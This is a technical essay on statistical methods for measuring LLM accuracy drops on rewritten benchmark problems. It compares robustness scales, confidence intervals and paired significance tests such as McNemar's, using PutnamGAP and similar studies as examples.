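A drop measured in **percentage points** counts every lost answer equally, so it is the right measure for estimating how many more failures to expect. On 1,000 problems like PutnamGAP's, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give about 149 fewer correct answers after the numbers were changed, and GPT-4o mini about 26 fewer. Using points to measure robustness means treating a fall from 4% to 1% as no worse than a fall from 60% to 57%, which is hard to defend.

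**Relative drops** are comparable if rewriting gives every solved problem the same chance of failure and never helps a model solve the others. Their weakness is that they treat successes and failures differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the smallest relative drop in accuracy of the three models but the largest relative rise in failures, although both figures come from the same answers.

Estimating memorisation requires a different denominator, the failure rate on the variants. Under the simple assumptions used above for the ceiling, the drop is m(1 − s), where m is the memorised share and 1 − s is that failure rate, so dividing the drop by the failure rate gives m. The result is 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 3% for GPT-4o mini. These figures shouldn't be treated as real estimates, because a new problem may be harder than the original and a model may memorise easy solutions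 more readily than hard ones. But they show that the model with the smallest relative drop could have memorised the most.

**Log-odds** treat successes and failures symmetrically and have no floor or ceiling. Using them to compare drops relies on the assumption that rewriting multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every level of ability. Small changes in accuracy near 0% or 100% look very large in log-odds. A fall from 99.8% to 98% has about the same odds ratio as a fall from 50% to 9%, and it is debatable whether the two are equally serious.

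An odds ratio calculated from overall accuracy can also differ from the odds ratio on each problem. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in half of the test set and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, and rewriting the problems multiplies its odds on every one by 0.44. Its chances fall to about 80% and 5%, so its overall accuracy falls from 50% to 42%, an overall odds ratio of 0.73. A model with a 50% chance on every problem would have the same baseline and the same change in odds on each problem, but an overall odds ratio of 0.44.

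**The probit scale** assumes that a model succeeds when a normally distributed quantity passes a threshold. It behaves much like log-odds for mid-range accuracies but differs near 0% and 100%. Halving the odds of success lowers the probit value by 0.43 for a model at 50% accuracy, but by only 0.29 for a model at 4%. This is why GPT-4o mini has the largest loss by odds ratio and the smallest by probit.

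An evaluator has no general way to tell from two accuracies which of these assumptions is right, but can report both accuracies and check whether a ranking holds on several scales. If it doesn't, the ranking depends on an assumption about the scale, and readers need to know which one.

### PutnamGAP's robustness score

Hao and colleagues propose a robustness score, R, designed to avoid the problems of a simple ratio. For each problem, they subtract the result on the variant from the result on the original, which gives 1 for a loss, 0 for no change and −1 for a gain. They divide this difference by σ, a pooled standard deviation of the two sets of results, and convert it to a factor between 0 and 1. A typical loss gets a factor of one half, and no change or a gain is meant to get a factor of about 1. R is the average factor over all problems.

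For right-or-wrong answers this is simpler than it looks. Every loss has the same size, 1/σ, so every loss is a typical loss and σ cancels out. If L is the share of problems that the model solved as originals and failed as variants, then

R = 1 − L/2

A model can only lose problems that it originally solved, so L cannot exceed baseline accuracy. Even if GPT-4o mini had failed every variant, its score would have been about 0.98, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's could have fallen as low as 0.61.

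The published scores for new numbers range from 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.986 for GPT-4o mini across the 18 models, with Claude Opus 4 at 0.949. The rank correlation between this score and baseline accuracy is −0.96, so ranking models from highest to lowest score is almost the same as ranking them from weakest to strongest. Hao and colleagues warn that for weak models "a high R is not evidence of robustness" and may reflect low headroom, and they advise reporting accuracy next to it. Their warning is correct, but the problem affects the whole ranking, not only the weakest models.

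The formula in the paper also doesn't match the description. To ignore gains smoothly, Hao and colleagues use the function (1/k) × ln(1 + e^(kd)), where d is the standardised difference and k is 0.5. At d = 0 this equals 1.39 instead of 0, so the formula also penalises unchanged problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, each unchanged problem would get a factor of 0.65, and the overall score would be near 0.6. The published scores are much closer to 1 − L/2, but don't match it exactly. Claude Opus 4 lost at least 12.7% of the problems, so 1 − L/2 would put its score at 0.937 or lower.

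### Ratios from two or three correct answers

Hao and colleagues reject the plain ratio of variant to original accuracy because it becomes unstable as the baseline approaches zero. A test with 52 originals and 260 variants shows how unstable. Suppose a model has a true baseline of 5% and solves 10 of the variants, or 3.8%. If that is also its true accuracy on variants, its true relative drop is 23%. The estimate depends on how many originals it happens to solve:

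| Originals solved | Probability | Drop in points | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | −3.8 | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 19% | −1.9 | −100% | 2.04 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.9 | 33% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 14% | 3.8 | 50% | 0.48 |

If a model gets three answers right at baseline instead of two, its relative drop can go from zero to a third. The drop in points changes by only 1.9, which a reader can see is small. "Lost 33% of its accuracy" sounds like a substantial finding even when it depends on a single answer.

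A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each set before dividing, as Hao and colleagues do when they calculate σ. This keeps the ratio finite, but with no correct answers on the originals, the adjusted baseline of 0.9% comes entirely from the added half success, and accuracy on the variants appears to be more than four times as high.

Ratios are still unreliable when the baseline is only 10 correct answers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a rerun of GSM-Symbolic in which the small model Gemma-2b-it solved 10 of the 100 originals and 7.5% of the variants, a relative drop of 25%. With 9 correct originals the drop would have been 17%, and with 11 it would have been 32%.

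### Comparing models with similar baselines

If two models have the same baseline, the one with the lower accuracy on the variants has the larger drop, whether the drop is measured in points, as a ratio, in log-odds or in probits. Comparing models of similar ability therefore avoids most of the difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* comes fairly close to this, because most of its models were strong on the original competition problems. It applies 13 changes to the text, such as reversing the letters of each word, and gives the model instructions for undoing them. It reports average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 47% and 53% for two open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B. No reasonable change of scale would close a gap that large. But Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts, so even a clear difference between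 drops may not reflect a difference in reasoning.

An evaluator can also equalise headroom by choosing problems separately for each model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses only problems that a model solved on every attempt, so each case starts at 100%. It labels a case robust if the largest drop over seven kinds of rewrite is at most 10 points, and spurious if that drop is at least 25 points. However, selecting perfect baselines brings back regression to the mean, and taking the largest of seven drops tends to pick one that chance has inflated.

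With enough models, an evaluator can instead fit a trend and check whether a model does better on the variants than expected for its baseline. Wei and colleagues mention this approach, known as effective robustness, in their review of work on image classifiers. The evaluator still has to choose a scale. A straight line fitted to the accuracies of PutnamGAP's 18 models on originals and on variants with new numbers predicts that GPT-4o mini will solve about −1% of the variants. It solved 1.7%, which therefore counts as better than expected, even though it lost 60% of its accuracy. A line fitted to the log-odds predicts 2.1%, which makes the same result slightly worse than expected.

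## Confidence intervals for a drop

The interval for a drop of 8 points could run from 0.3 to 15.7 points if the method accounts for the pairing of each original with its variant, or from −5.8 to 21.8 if it doesn't. The choice of method matters even more when a model solves few questions, because the usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, then depends on a standard error calculated from two or three correct answers.

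### A single accuracy

The usual 95% confidence interval, called the normal-approximation interval, assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution. If a model solves none of 52 originals, its estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A model with a true accuracy of 2% would solve none of the 52 about 35% of the time, and in each of those cases the interval would miss the true value. The interval's coverage for this model is therefore about 65% instead of 95%.

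The Wilson interval calculates the standard error differently. It contains every possible true accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy a, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and so depends on p instead of a. Solving for p gives the two limits:

(a + z²/(2n) ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 0 of 52, the interval runs from 0% to 6.9%. A model with a true accuracy of 6.9% would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so a score of zero would be exactly 1.96 standard errors too low. The midpoint of the interval is the accuracy the model would have with about 1.9 more correct answers and 1.9 more wrong ones. The limits never fall below 0% or above 100%.

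The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting the observed score or lower, and its lower limit is the true accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting the observed score or higher. For a score of 0 out of 52, the upper limit solves (1 − p)^52 = 0.025, which gives 6.8%. The method's coverage is never below 95% but is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

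A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each accuracy is before the test, and updates it with the results to get the posterior. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible under the prior, the posterior after k correct answers out of n is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, provided that the prior is reasonable.

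The table gives all four intervals in percentages:

| Correct answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 52 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 6.9 | 0 to 6.8 | 0.05 to 6.7 |
| 3 of 52 | −0.6 to 12.1 | 2.0 to 15.6 | 1.2 to 15.9 | 2.1 to 15.7 |

With 3 correct answers, the normal interval is too low at both ends, while the other three intervals extend above 15%. The choice of interval hardly matters in the middle of the scale. For 51 correct answers out of 100, the normal interval runs from 41.2% to 60.8% and the Wilson interval from 41.3% to 60.6%.

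### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated evaluations, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers.

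With 100 questions, normal intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell well short of its intended coverage on small sets. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their intended coverage even on the smallest sets, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

The 92.5% is an average over the whole range of accuracies, so it understates the problem for weak models. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 2%, the normal interval's coverage is about 87%.

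The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew accuracies from narrower distributions, such as one centred near 17%. With these distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals.

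Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, where the central limit theorem guarantees that an average is approximately normal, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation usually works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are no worse on large sets.

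Near the floor, the number of correct answers is a better guide to whether the normal interval is reliable than the number of questions. GPT-4o mini solved about 18 of PutnamGAP's 1,051 variants with new numbers. The normal interval for its accuracy runs from 0.9% to 2.5% and the Wilson interval from 1.1% to 2.7%, so the two differ visibly even on a test this large. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved most of the same variants, the two intervals are practically the same.

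### Two independent sets

When the originals and the variants are unrelated questions, an evaluator can build an interval for the drop from the two separate Wilson intervals. This is the statistician Robert Newcombe's hybrid score interval, one of seven methods compared in *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022). Let a₁ be the baseline accuracy, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and let a₂ be the variant accuracy, with limits l₂ and u₂. The limits for the drop are

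lower = (a₁ − a₂) − √((a₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − a₂)²)

upper = (a₁ − a₂) + √((u₁ − a₁)² + (a₂ − l₂)²)

The lower limit combines how much the baseline accuracy could be overestimated with how much the variant accuracy could be underestimated. The upper limit combines the opposite errors. The combined errors can differ in size between the two limits, so the interval may not be symmetrical.

The asymmetry matters at low accuracy. A model that solves 3 of 52 originals and 18 of 260 unrelated variants shows a rise of 1.2 points. The normal interval for the drop runs from −8.2 to 5.9 points, and Newcombe's from −6.5 to 9.0. Newcombe's interval reaches further in the direction of a drop because the true baseline accuracy could easily be 15% but can't be below zero. If the model solves nothing in either set, the normal interval has zero width, while Newcombe's runs from −1.5 to 6.9 points.

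The Miettinen-Nurminen interval applies Wilson's idea directly to the difference. For each possible drop, the evaluator finds the best-fitting pair of accuracies that differ by that amount and calculates the standard error from them. The interval contains every drop that differs from the observed one by no more than 1.96 times the standard error calculated for that drop. The calculation needs a computer because it involves solving a cubic equation repeatedly, as *Asymptotic Confidence Intervals (CIs) for a Difference Between Two Independent Proportions* explains. With 51 of 100 originals and 43 of 100 variants correct, the interval is −5.8 to 21.5 points, and Newcombe's formula gives −5.7 to 21.3.

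Both methods assume independent questions, so neither suits a test with several variants of each original.

Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals for the difference between two independent accuracies also had coverage far below the target on small sets. They mention Newcombe's interval as a better option but consider it harder to implement. They recommend drawing many random values from each accuracy's Beta posterior, subtracting them in pairs and taking the middle 95% of the differences. The resulting intervals had excellent coverage at every size they tested.

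They also recommend the method because it gives the probability that one accuracy is higher than the other. That probability can be misleading when the sets differ in size and accuracy is very low. Suppose a model solves 0 of 52 originals and 0 of 260 variants. The posteriors are Beta(1, 53) and Beta(1, 261), with means of 1.9% and 0.4%, and the calculation gives an 83% probability that accuracy dropped. Observed accuracy is zero on both sets, and the apparent drop comes from the uniform prior, which has more influence on the smaller set. A prior that makes similar accuracies more likely would avoid this.

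### One variant of each original

Suppose a model answers 100 originals and one variant of each, with these hypothetical results:

| | Variant solved | Variant failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| Original failed | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

The drop is 8 points. It depends only on the 16 discordant pairs, 12 that the model solved only as originals and 4 that it solved only as variants. Let n be the number of pairs, and let b and c be the numbers of these two kinds of discordant pair. The drop is then (b − c)/n, and its paired standard error is

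√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 3.9 points here. The paired normal interval is 0.3 to 15.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives −5.8 to 21.8.

Ignoring the pairing makes the interval 80% wider here. The effect was smaller in the simulations of matched medical samples in *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, where unpaired 95% intervals contained the true value about 96% to 98% of the time.

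Like the normal interval for a single accuracy, the paired normal interval can have zero width. This happens when no pair is discordant, even though the model could still have a small true drop. Three alternatives avoid this problem.

**Tango's score interval** extends Wilson's idea to pairs. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, developed it for medical studies that give two treatments or tests to the same or matched patients. It contains every possible drop λ for which

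|b − c − nλ| ≤ 1.96 × √(n(2q + λ(1 − λ)))

Here q is the best estimate of the share of pairs solved only as variants if the true drop is λ. It is the larger solution of the quadratic equation

2nq² − (b + c − (2n − b + c)λ)q − cλ(1 − λ) = 0

An evaluator can find the two limits by trying values of λ. If no pair is discordant, the limits are ±z²/(n + z²), where z is again 1.96.

**Newcombe's paired interval** adjusts the hybrid score interval for the correlation between paired results. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) replaces the sum under each square root, x² + y², with x² − 2φxy + y², where x and y are the same two distances as before and φ is the correlation. The method first reduces a positive correlation slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67 in the example. Unlike Tango's interval, this one depends on how many of the pairs with the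 same result both times were solved and how many were failed.

**The Bonett-Price interval** is the easiest to calculate. The evaluator adds one imaginary pair of each discordant kind, which changes b to b + 1, c to c + 1 and n to n + 2. The evaluator then uses the paired normal formula with these new values.

The next table gives the intervals, in points, for the 100 pairs above and for a weak model that solves the same 3 of 52 templates both times:

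| Method | 12 against 4 in 100 pairs | No discordant pairs in 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired normal | −5.8 to 21.8 | −9.0 to 9.0 |
| Unpaired Newcombe | −5.7 to 21.3 | −10.6 to 10.6 |
| Paired normal | 0.3 to 15.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Paired Newcombe | 0.1 to 15.7 | −7.1 to 7.1 |
| Tango | 0.2 to 16.6 | −6.9 to 6.9 |
| Bonett-Price | −0.2 to 15.9 | −5.1 to 5.1 |

For the first model, three of the four paired intervals exclude zero and the Bonett-Price interval includes it, but all four have lower limits less than half a point from zero. These are not different findings, because every paired method allows a true drop of anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 points. An evaluator who chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the interval excludes zero.

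The disagreement can be larger with fewer pairs. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to the R package ratesci, applies ten methods to a medical study of 21 children with 8 discordant pairs, 7 in one direction and 1 in the other. All ten intervals exclude zero. The guide then repeats eight of the methods with a continuity correction, which widens an interval to account for counts changing in whole steps, and six of the eight include zero.

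### How well the paired intervals work

One of Tango's simulations closely resembles a drop caused by rewriting, as it corresponds to a model that solves 80% of originals and 70% of variants and never solves a variant whose original it failed. The normal interval had 80.0% coverage with 30 pairs, 87.7% with 50 and 91.5% with 80. Tango's interval had 98.4%, 98.0% and 94.3% coverage, so it was wider than necessary on the smaller sets.

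The normal interval does badly here because a small sample often contains too few losses. If the model loses only one of 30 problems, the interval ends at 9.8 points, just below the true drop of 10. If it loses none, the interval has zero width. One or the other happens in 18% of samples.

Newcombe calculated exact coverage for 9,100 combinations of true rates and sample sizes, with 10 to 100 pairs. Coverage of the paired normal interval averaged 85.4% and fell below 0.1% in the worst case, where discordant pairs were so rare that a sample would hardly ever contain one. Coverage of Newcombe's interval averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90.3%.

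Neither Tango's nor Newcombe's interval guarantees 95% coverage in every case (*A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function*, 2021). Simulation studies disagree about which paired method is best. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) describes one study that recommends Tango's interval and another that favors an adjusted normal interval. Either Tango's or Newcombe's interval seems a sensible default for a weak model, since both are usable even with few or no discordant pairs.

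Despite its name, the exact conditional interval can be very inaccurate and is best avoided. It treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that are losses. If a model has 12 losses and no gains in 100 pairs, this method gives an interval from 5.6 to 12 points, which excludes any drop larger than the observed one. Tango's interval runs from 7.0 to 19.8 points. In the simulation with no gains, Tango found that the exact conditional interval had only 37% to 39% coverage.

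Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired results, usually with a positive correlation between the two results in a pair. On small sets, the normal and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the target, while a Bayesian model of the pairs did much better. However, they drew the two true accuracies separately, so these differed by 33 points on average, far more than most drops on rewritten problems. When they made the true accuracies equal, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. Their results are therefore a weaker reason to abandon the normal interval for small drops at middling accuracy than for large drops. The paired simulations also didn't compare the Bayesian model with Tango's or Newcombe's interval, so they don't show that it is better than either.

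### Several variants of each original

With several variants per original, the evaluator can reduce each template to one number, its observed drop, and calculate an interval from those numbers. The t interval is

average drop ± t × SE(drop)

where SE(drop) is the standard error calculated from the spread of the per-template drops. The multiplier t replaces 1.96 to allow for error in estimating that spread. It is 1.98 for 100 templates, 2.01 for 52, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5. Miller's formula for paired differences in grouped questions gives almost the same standard error, but with the usual 1.96 it would make the interval too narrow when there are few templates.

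This method assumes that the templates are independent and that their average drop is roughly normally distributed. It makes no assumption about how the variants within a template are related. The normality assumption is doubtful for weak models, because most of their templates have a drop of exactly zero.

A t interval for the drop can be too narrow when few templates show any change. Suppose the model that solved 3 of 52 originals and 18 of 260 variants solved all 15 variants of those three originals, and one variant in each of three other templates. The interval would run from −2.5 to 0.2 points, based on three templates with a small rise and 49 with no change. Now suppose that in 5% of all such templates the model would solve the original and fail every variant. A sample of 52 would contain none of these templates 7% of the time, and the evaluator would then see no sign of the 5-point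 loss they cause.

If the 18 solved variants instead came from four templates whose originals the model failed, the t interval would run from −11.0 to 8.7 points, a more believable range for so few correct answers.

A simple check for a weak model is to pick one variant of each original at random and calculate Tango's interval. This discards data, so the interval will often be wider than necessary, but it still has nonzero width when the sample has no discordant pairs. Reporting how many templates have a nonzero drop also helps readers judge how much to trust a t interval.

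**The template bootstrap** replaces the t formula with resampling. From a test with 52 templates, the evaluator draws 52 at random with replacement, keeping each template's original and all its variants together, and calculates the drop. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The evaluator shouldn't resample variants individually, because variants of the same template are not independent.

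Like the t interval, the bootstrap assumes that the templates are independent, but it has no correction for small samples. With 10 templates, its interval is typically about 18% narrower than the t interval. It also can't produce a kind of template that the sample lacks, so if every observed drop is zero, every resampled drop is zero.

The bootstrap's main advantage is that it works for quantities without a simple formula, such as the difference between two models' relative drops. But when the baseline is low, the relative drop may be undefined in some resamples. If a model solved 3 of 52 originals, for example, about 5% of resamples will contain no solved originals.

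**A hierarchical Bayesian model** describes the templates and the answers together. Bowyer and colleagues give one for a single accuracy on grouped questions, with an overall accuracy θ and a number d that controls how similar the groups are. Each group's accuracy is drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, and each answer in the group is correct with that probability. All groups have an accuracy close to θ if d is large, while a small d means that the tested model tends to solve most of a group or almost none of it.

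They fit it by drawing 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weighting each pair by how probable it makes the observed results. They then resample the values of θ according to these weights and take the middle 95%. Their slowest Bayesian calculation took about a fifth of a second, so computing time is not an obstacle.

In their simulations of grouped questions, only this Bayesian method had the right coverage at every size. The normal interval still had the wrong coverage on small sets, even with clustered standard errors. The comparison again favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated groups followed the model it used. The result held when they changed the distribution of overall accuracy, but they did not vary the group structure.

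To measure a drop, an evaluator would have to extend this model to give each template two related probabilities, one for its original and one for its variants. Bowyer and colleagues' prior for d implies a 63% probability that the intraclass correlation is above one half. With hundreds of templates the data would outweigh that assumption, but with ten it could noticeably change the width of the interval, so the evaluator should try several priors and report whether the result changes.

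### Overlapping intervals

Separate error bars for the originals and the variants, which readers often use to judge a drop, can overlap even when the paired normal interval for the drop excludes zero. This happens in the 12-against-4 example, where the separate normal intervals are 41.2% to 60.8% for the originals and 33.3% to 52.7% for the variants, an overlap of more than 11 points.

Checking whether the two accuracies' confidence intervals overlap is a poor test for a drop, partly because separate intervals ignore the pairing. But it is a poor test even for independent sets. Two 95% intervals overlap until the accuracies differ by 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), whereas the interval for the difference excludes zero once they differ by more than 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both standard errors are 5 points, these thresholds are 19.6 and 13.9 points, so a drop of 16 points would be statistically significant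 even though the two intervals overlap.

Ian Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation, notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. A gap between the intervals is fairly strong evidence of a difference, if the intervals include all the relevant noise, but an overlap is inconclusive. Gulati and colleagues counted the models whose intervals don't overlap, so they could have missed models with a smaller but still detectable drop on the same 100 problems.

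Bars that show one standard error either side of the accuracy lead to the opposite error, because they have only about 68% coverage. If two such bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for independent sets is about 0.16, so a small gap between them is weak evidence of a drop. Arawjo finds that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they usually plot standard errors, and that in many charts they don't state what the bars represent.

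One of Arawjo's examples is a chart from Anthropic labeled "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The label doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the bootstrap resampled only repeated attempts at the same problems, as the wording suggests, the bars leave out the noise from the choice of problems. A complete label would give the confidence level, the method, the number of templates and the resampled unit.

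The clearest chart for comparing originals with variants has one bar for each model, showing the drop and its paired interval. Miller similarly recommends comparing two models in a table that gives the difference between their scores, its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation between the scores.

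## Significance tests for paired answers

In the earlier example of 100 originals with one variant each, a model solves 12 problems only in their original form and 4 only in their variant form. A significance test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if rewriting made no difference.

### McNemar's test

If rewriting makes no difference, a discordant pair is as likely to be a loss (only the original solved) as a gain (only the variant solved), like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is based on this assumption. It leaves out pairs with the same result both times because they carry no information about direction.

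With 16 discordant pairs, the probability of 12 or more losses is 2,517/65,536, or 0.038. This is the one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the direction of a drop. The two-sided p-value also counts results with 12 or more gains, which have the same probability, so it is twice as large, 0.077.

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. The probability of exactly 12 losses is 0.028, and subtracting it from the two-sided p-value gives 0.049. McNemar's own version compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with a normal distribution, where b is the number of losses and c the number of gains. Here that value is 2, which gives a p-value of 0.046. Some textbooks add a continuity correction, which reduces the difference between b and c by 1.

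Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version finds a difference when there is none. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a significance threshold of 5%:

| Version | P-value for 12 against 4 | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.077 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
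| Mid-p | 0.049 | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Normal approximation | 0.046 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Normal with continuity correction | 0.080 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The exact test is too cautious because the counts change in whole steps. With 16 discordant pairs, a 13–3 split gives a p-value of 0.021 and a 12–4 split gives 0.077, and no split gives a value in between. At the 5% level, the exact test therefore has a false-positive rate of only 2.1%. The mid-p test also rejects at 12–4, which raises its rate to 7.7%. With 15 discordant pairs, the mid-p test's rate is 3.5%, and its average rate over the possible numbers of discordant pairs was below 5% in every scenario.

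Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the normal approximation if small violations of the 5% level are acceptable. They advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, also notes that the mid-p version is often preferred for small to moderate samples. The mid-p test seems the best default for a small set of originals, but as with the intervals, the evaluator has to choose the version before seeing the results.

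Hao and colleagues tested whether PutnamGAP's renamings also affect easier problems by applying two of them to ALG514, a set of 514 algebra word problems, and comparing the paired answers with McNemar's test. Replacing variable names with unrelated nouns lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 90.9%. The model lost 24 problems it had originally solved and gained 10 it had missed. The reported p-value of 0.024 matches the exact two-sided test, and the mid-p value would be 0.017. Replacing the names with random strings produced 35 losses and 13 gains (p = 0.002).

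The evidence in the first comparison comes from only 34 of the 514 problems. If the same net loss of 14 problems had come from 64 losses and 50 gains, the exact p-value would have been about 0.22. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the drop. Twelve losses and 4 gains give the same p-value in 100 pairs as in 10,000, although the drop is 8 points with 100 pairs and 0.08 points with 10,000.

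A high p-value also does not show that a model's answers are stable. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models the same 433 questions in two languages and found no significant difference in accuracy between the languages. Yet each model solved between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions in only one language, and the losses and gains nearly cancelled out.

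### The smallest possible p-value

A weak model can fail every variant without producing a significant result. If it solves five originals and none of their variants, all five discordant pairs are losses. Under the null hypothesis this has probability 1/32, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625. The model would have to solve six originals for the p-value to reach 0.031.

| Originals solved, with no variants solved | Exact, two-sided | Mid-p, or exact one-sided |
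|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

A single gain makes the requirement much stricter. With one gain, the exact two-sided test needs eight losses instead of six.

Many weak models solve too few originals to meet even the lower requirement. A model with a true accuracy of 5% solves six or more of 52 originals only about 4.5% of the time. With fewer than six solved, the exact test cannot show a significant drop, even if the model fails every variant.

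### One original against several variants

Testing several variants of each original lowers this limit. McNemar's test handles only one variant per original, but the same reasoning extends to several.

As before, let r be the number of variants per template. If nothing changed, the original is simply one of r + 1 interchangeable versions. Suppose the model solves S of those versions. The original is equally likely to be any of the r + 1, so the probability that it is among the solved ones is

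S/(r + 1)

The test statistic is the number of solved originals in the whole test. To find its distribution, the evaluator starts with no templates and adds them one at a time. If q is the value of S/(r + 1) for the next template, the new probability of k solved originals is

new P(k) = (1 − q) × old P(k) + q × old P(k − 1)

After the last template, the one-sided p-value is the probability of solving at least as many originals as the model did. Templates in which the model solved every version or none have q equal to 1 or 0, so they don't affect the p-value.

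When each original has one variant, this is McNemar's exact test. A discordant pair has S = 1 and q = 1/2, and all other pairs have no effect on the result.

Suppose a test has 20 templates, each with an original and five variants, and the model solves exactly three of the six versions in every template. Under the null hypothesis, the expected number of solved originals is 10. If the model solved 15, its accuracy would be 75% on the originals and 45% on the variants, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.021.

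S can also differ between templates. If only three templates are informative, with S equal to 1, 2 and 5, and the model solved all three originals, the p-value is 1/6 × 2/6 × 5/6, or 0.046. McNemar's test on one variant from each of these templates could not give a one-sided p-value below 0.125.

For a model that solves k originals and no variants, the smallest one-sided p-value is (1/(r + 1))^k. With five variants each, two solved originals give 0.028. With fifty variants, a single solved original gives 1/51, or 0.020. That would be fair evidence that this original differs from its variants, perhaps because the model memorised it, but it would not support a claim about the benchmark as a whole.

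Permutation tests use the same principle: they shuffle the labels "original" and "variant" and recalculate the result. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a permutation test to compare repeated outputs from an original prompt with those from an altered one. If both prompts produce the same distribution of outputs, the labels are interchangeable, so the p-value is valid whatever the shape of that distribution.

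The tested hypothesis is therefore stricter than "the average drop is zero". It requires the original to be a typical version of its template, so it can be false even when the average drop is zero. Suppose the model always solves either all or none of a template's five variants, perhaps because the script gives them a common wording, but its result on the original sometimes differs. If the model solves only the original in 12 templates and only the variants in 4, the one-against-many test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00008. The correct p-value is 0.038, from McNemar's test, because the five variants of each template amount to a single observation here.

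An evaluator can check for this by looking at the templates where the original disagrees with most of its variants. If the variants in those templates nearly always agree with each other, a test on one difference per template is safer. The one-against-many test also doesn't suit PutnamGAP's five different kinds of rewrite, because the new numbers alone could produce a significant result.

### Conditional logistic regression and mixed models

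The p-value can be supplemented with an estimate of how much rewriting changes the odds of success. Conditional logistic regression gives each template its own difficulty and assumes that rewriting multiplies the odds by the same factor, ψ, in all of them. If the answers are independent once the difficulty is fixed, the probability that the original is solved, given S, becomes

S/(S + ψ(r + 1 − S))

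This formula no longer includes difficulty, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it. When ψ = 1, the formula reduces to S/(r + 1), and the one-against-many test is a test of that value. In the example with 20 templates, the best estimate of ψ is 1/3, because 3/(3 + 3ψ) then equals the observed 15/20.

With one variant per original, the estimate is c/b. For 12 losses and 4 gains this is also 1/3. The odds ratio calculated from the two overall accuracies, 51% and 43%, is instead 0.72, because those accuracies average over easy and hard problems, as described earlier. If the model has no gains, the estimated ψ is zero, which is implausible, but the p-value is still usable.

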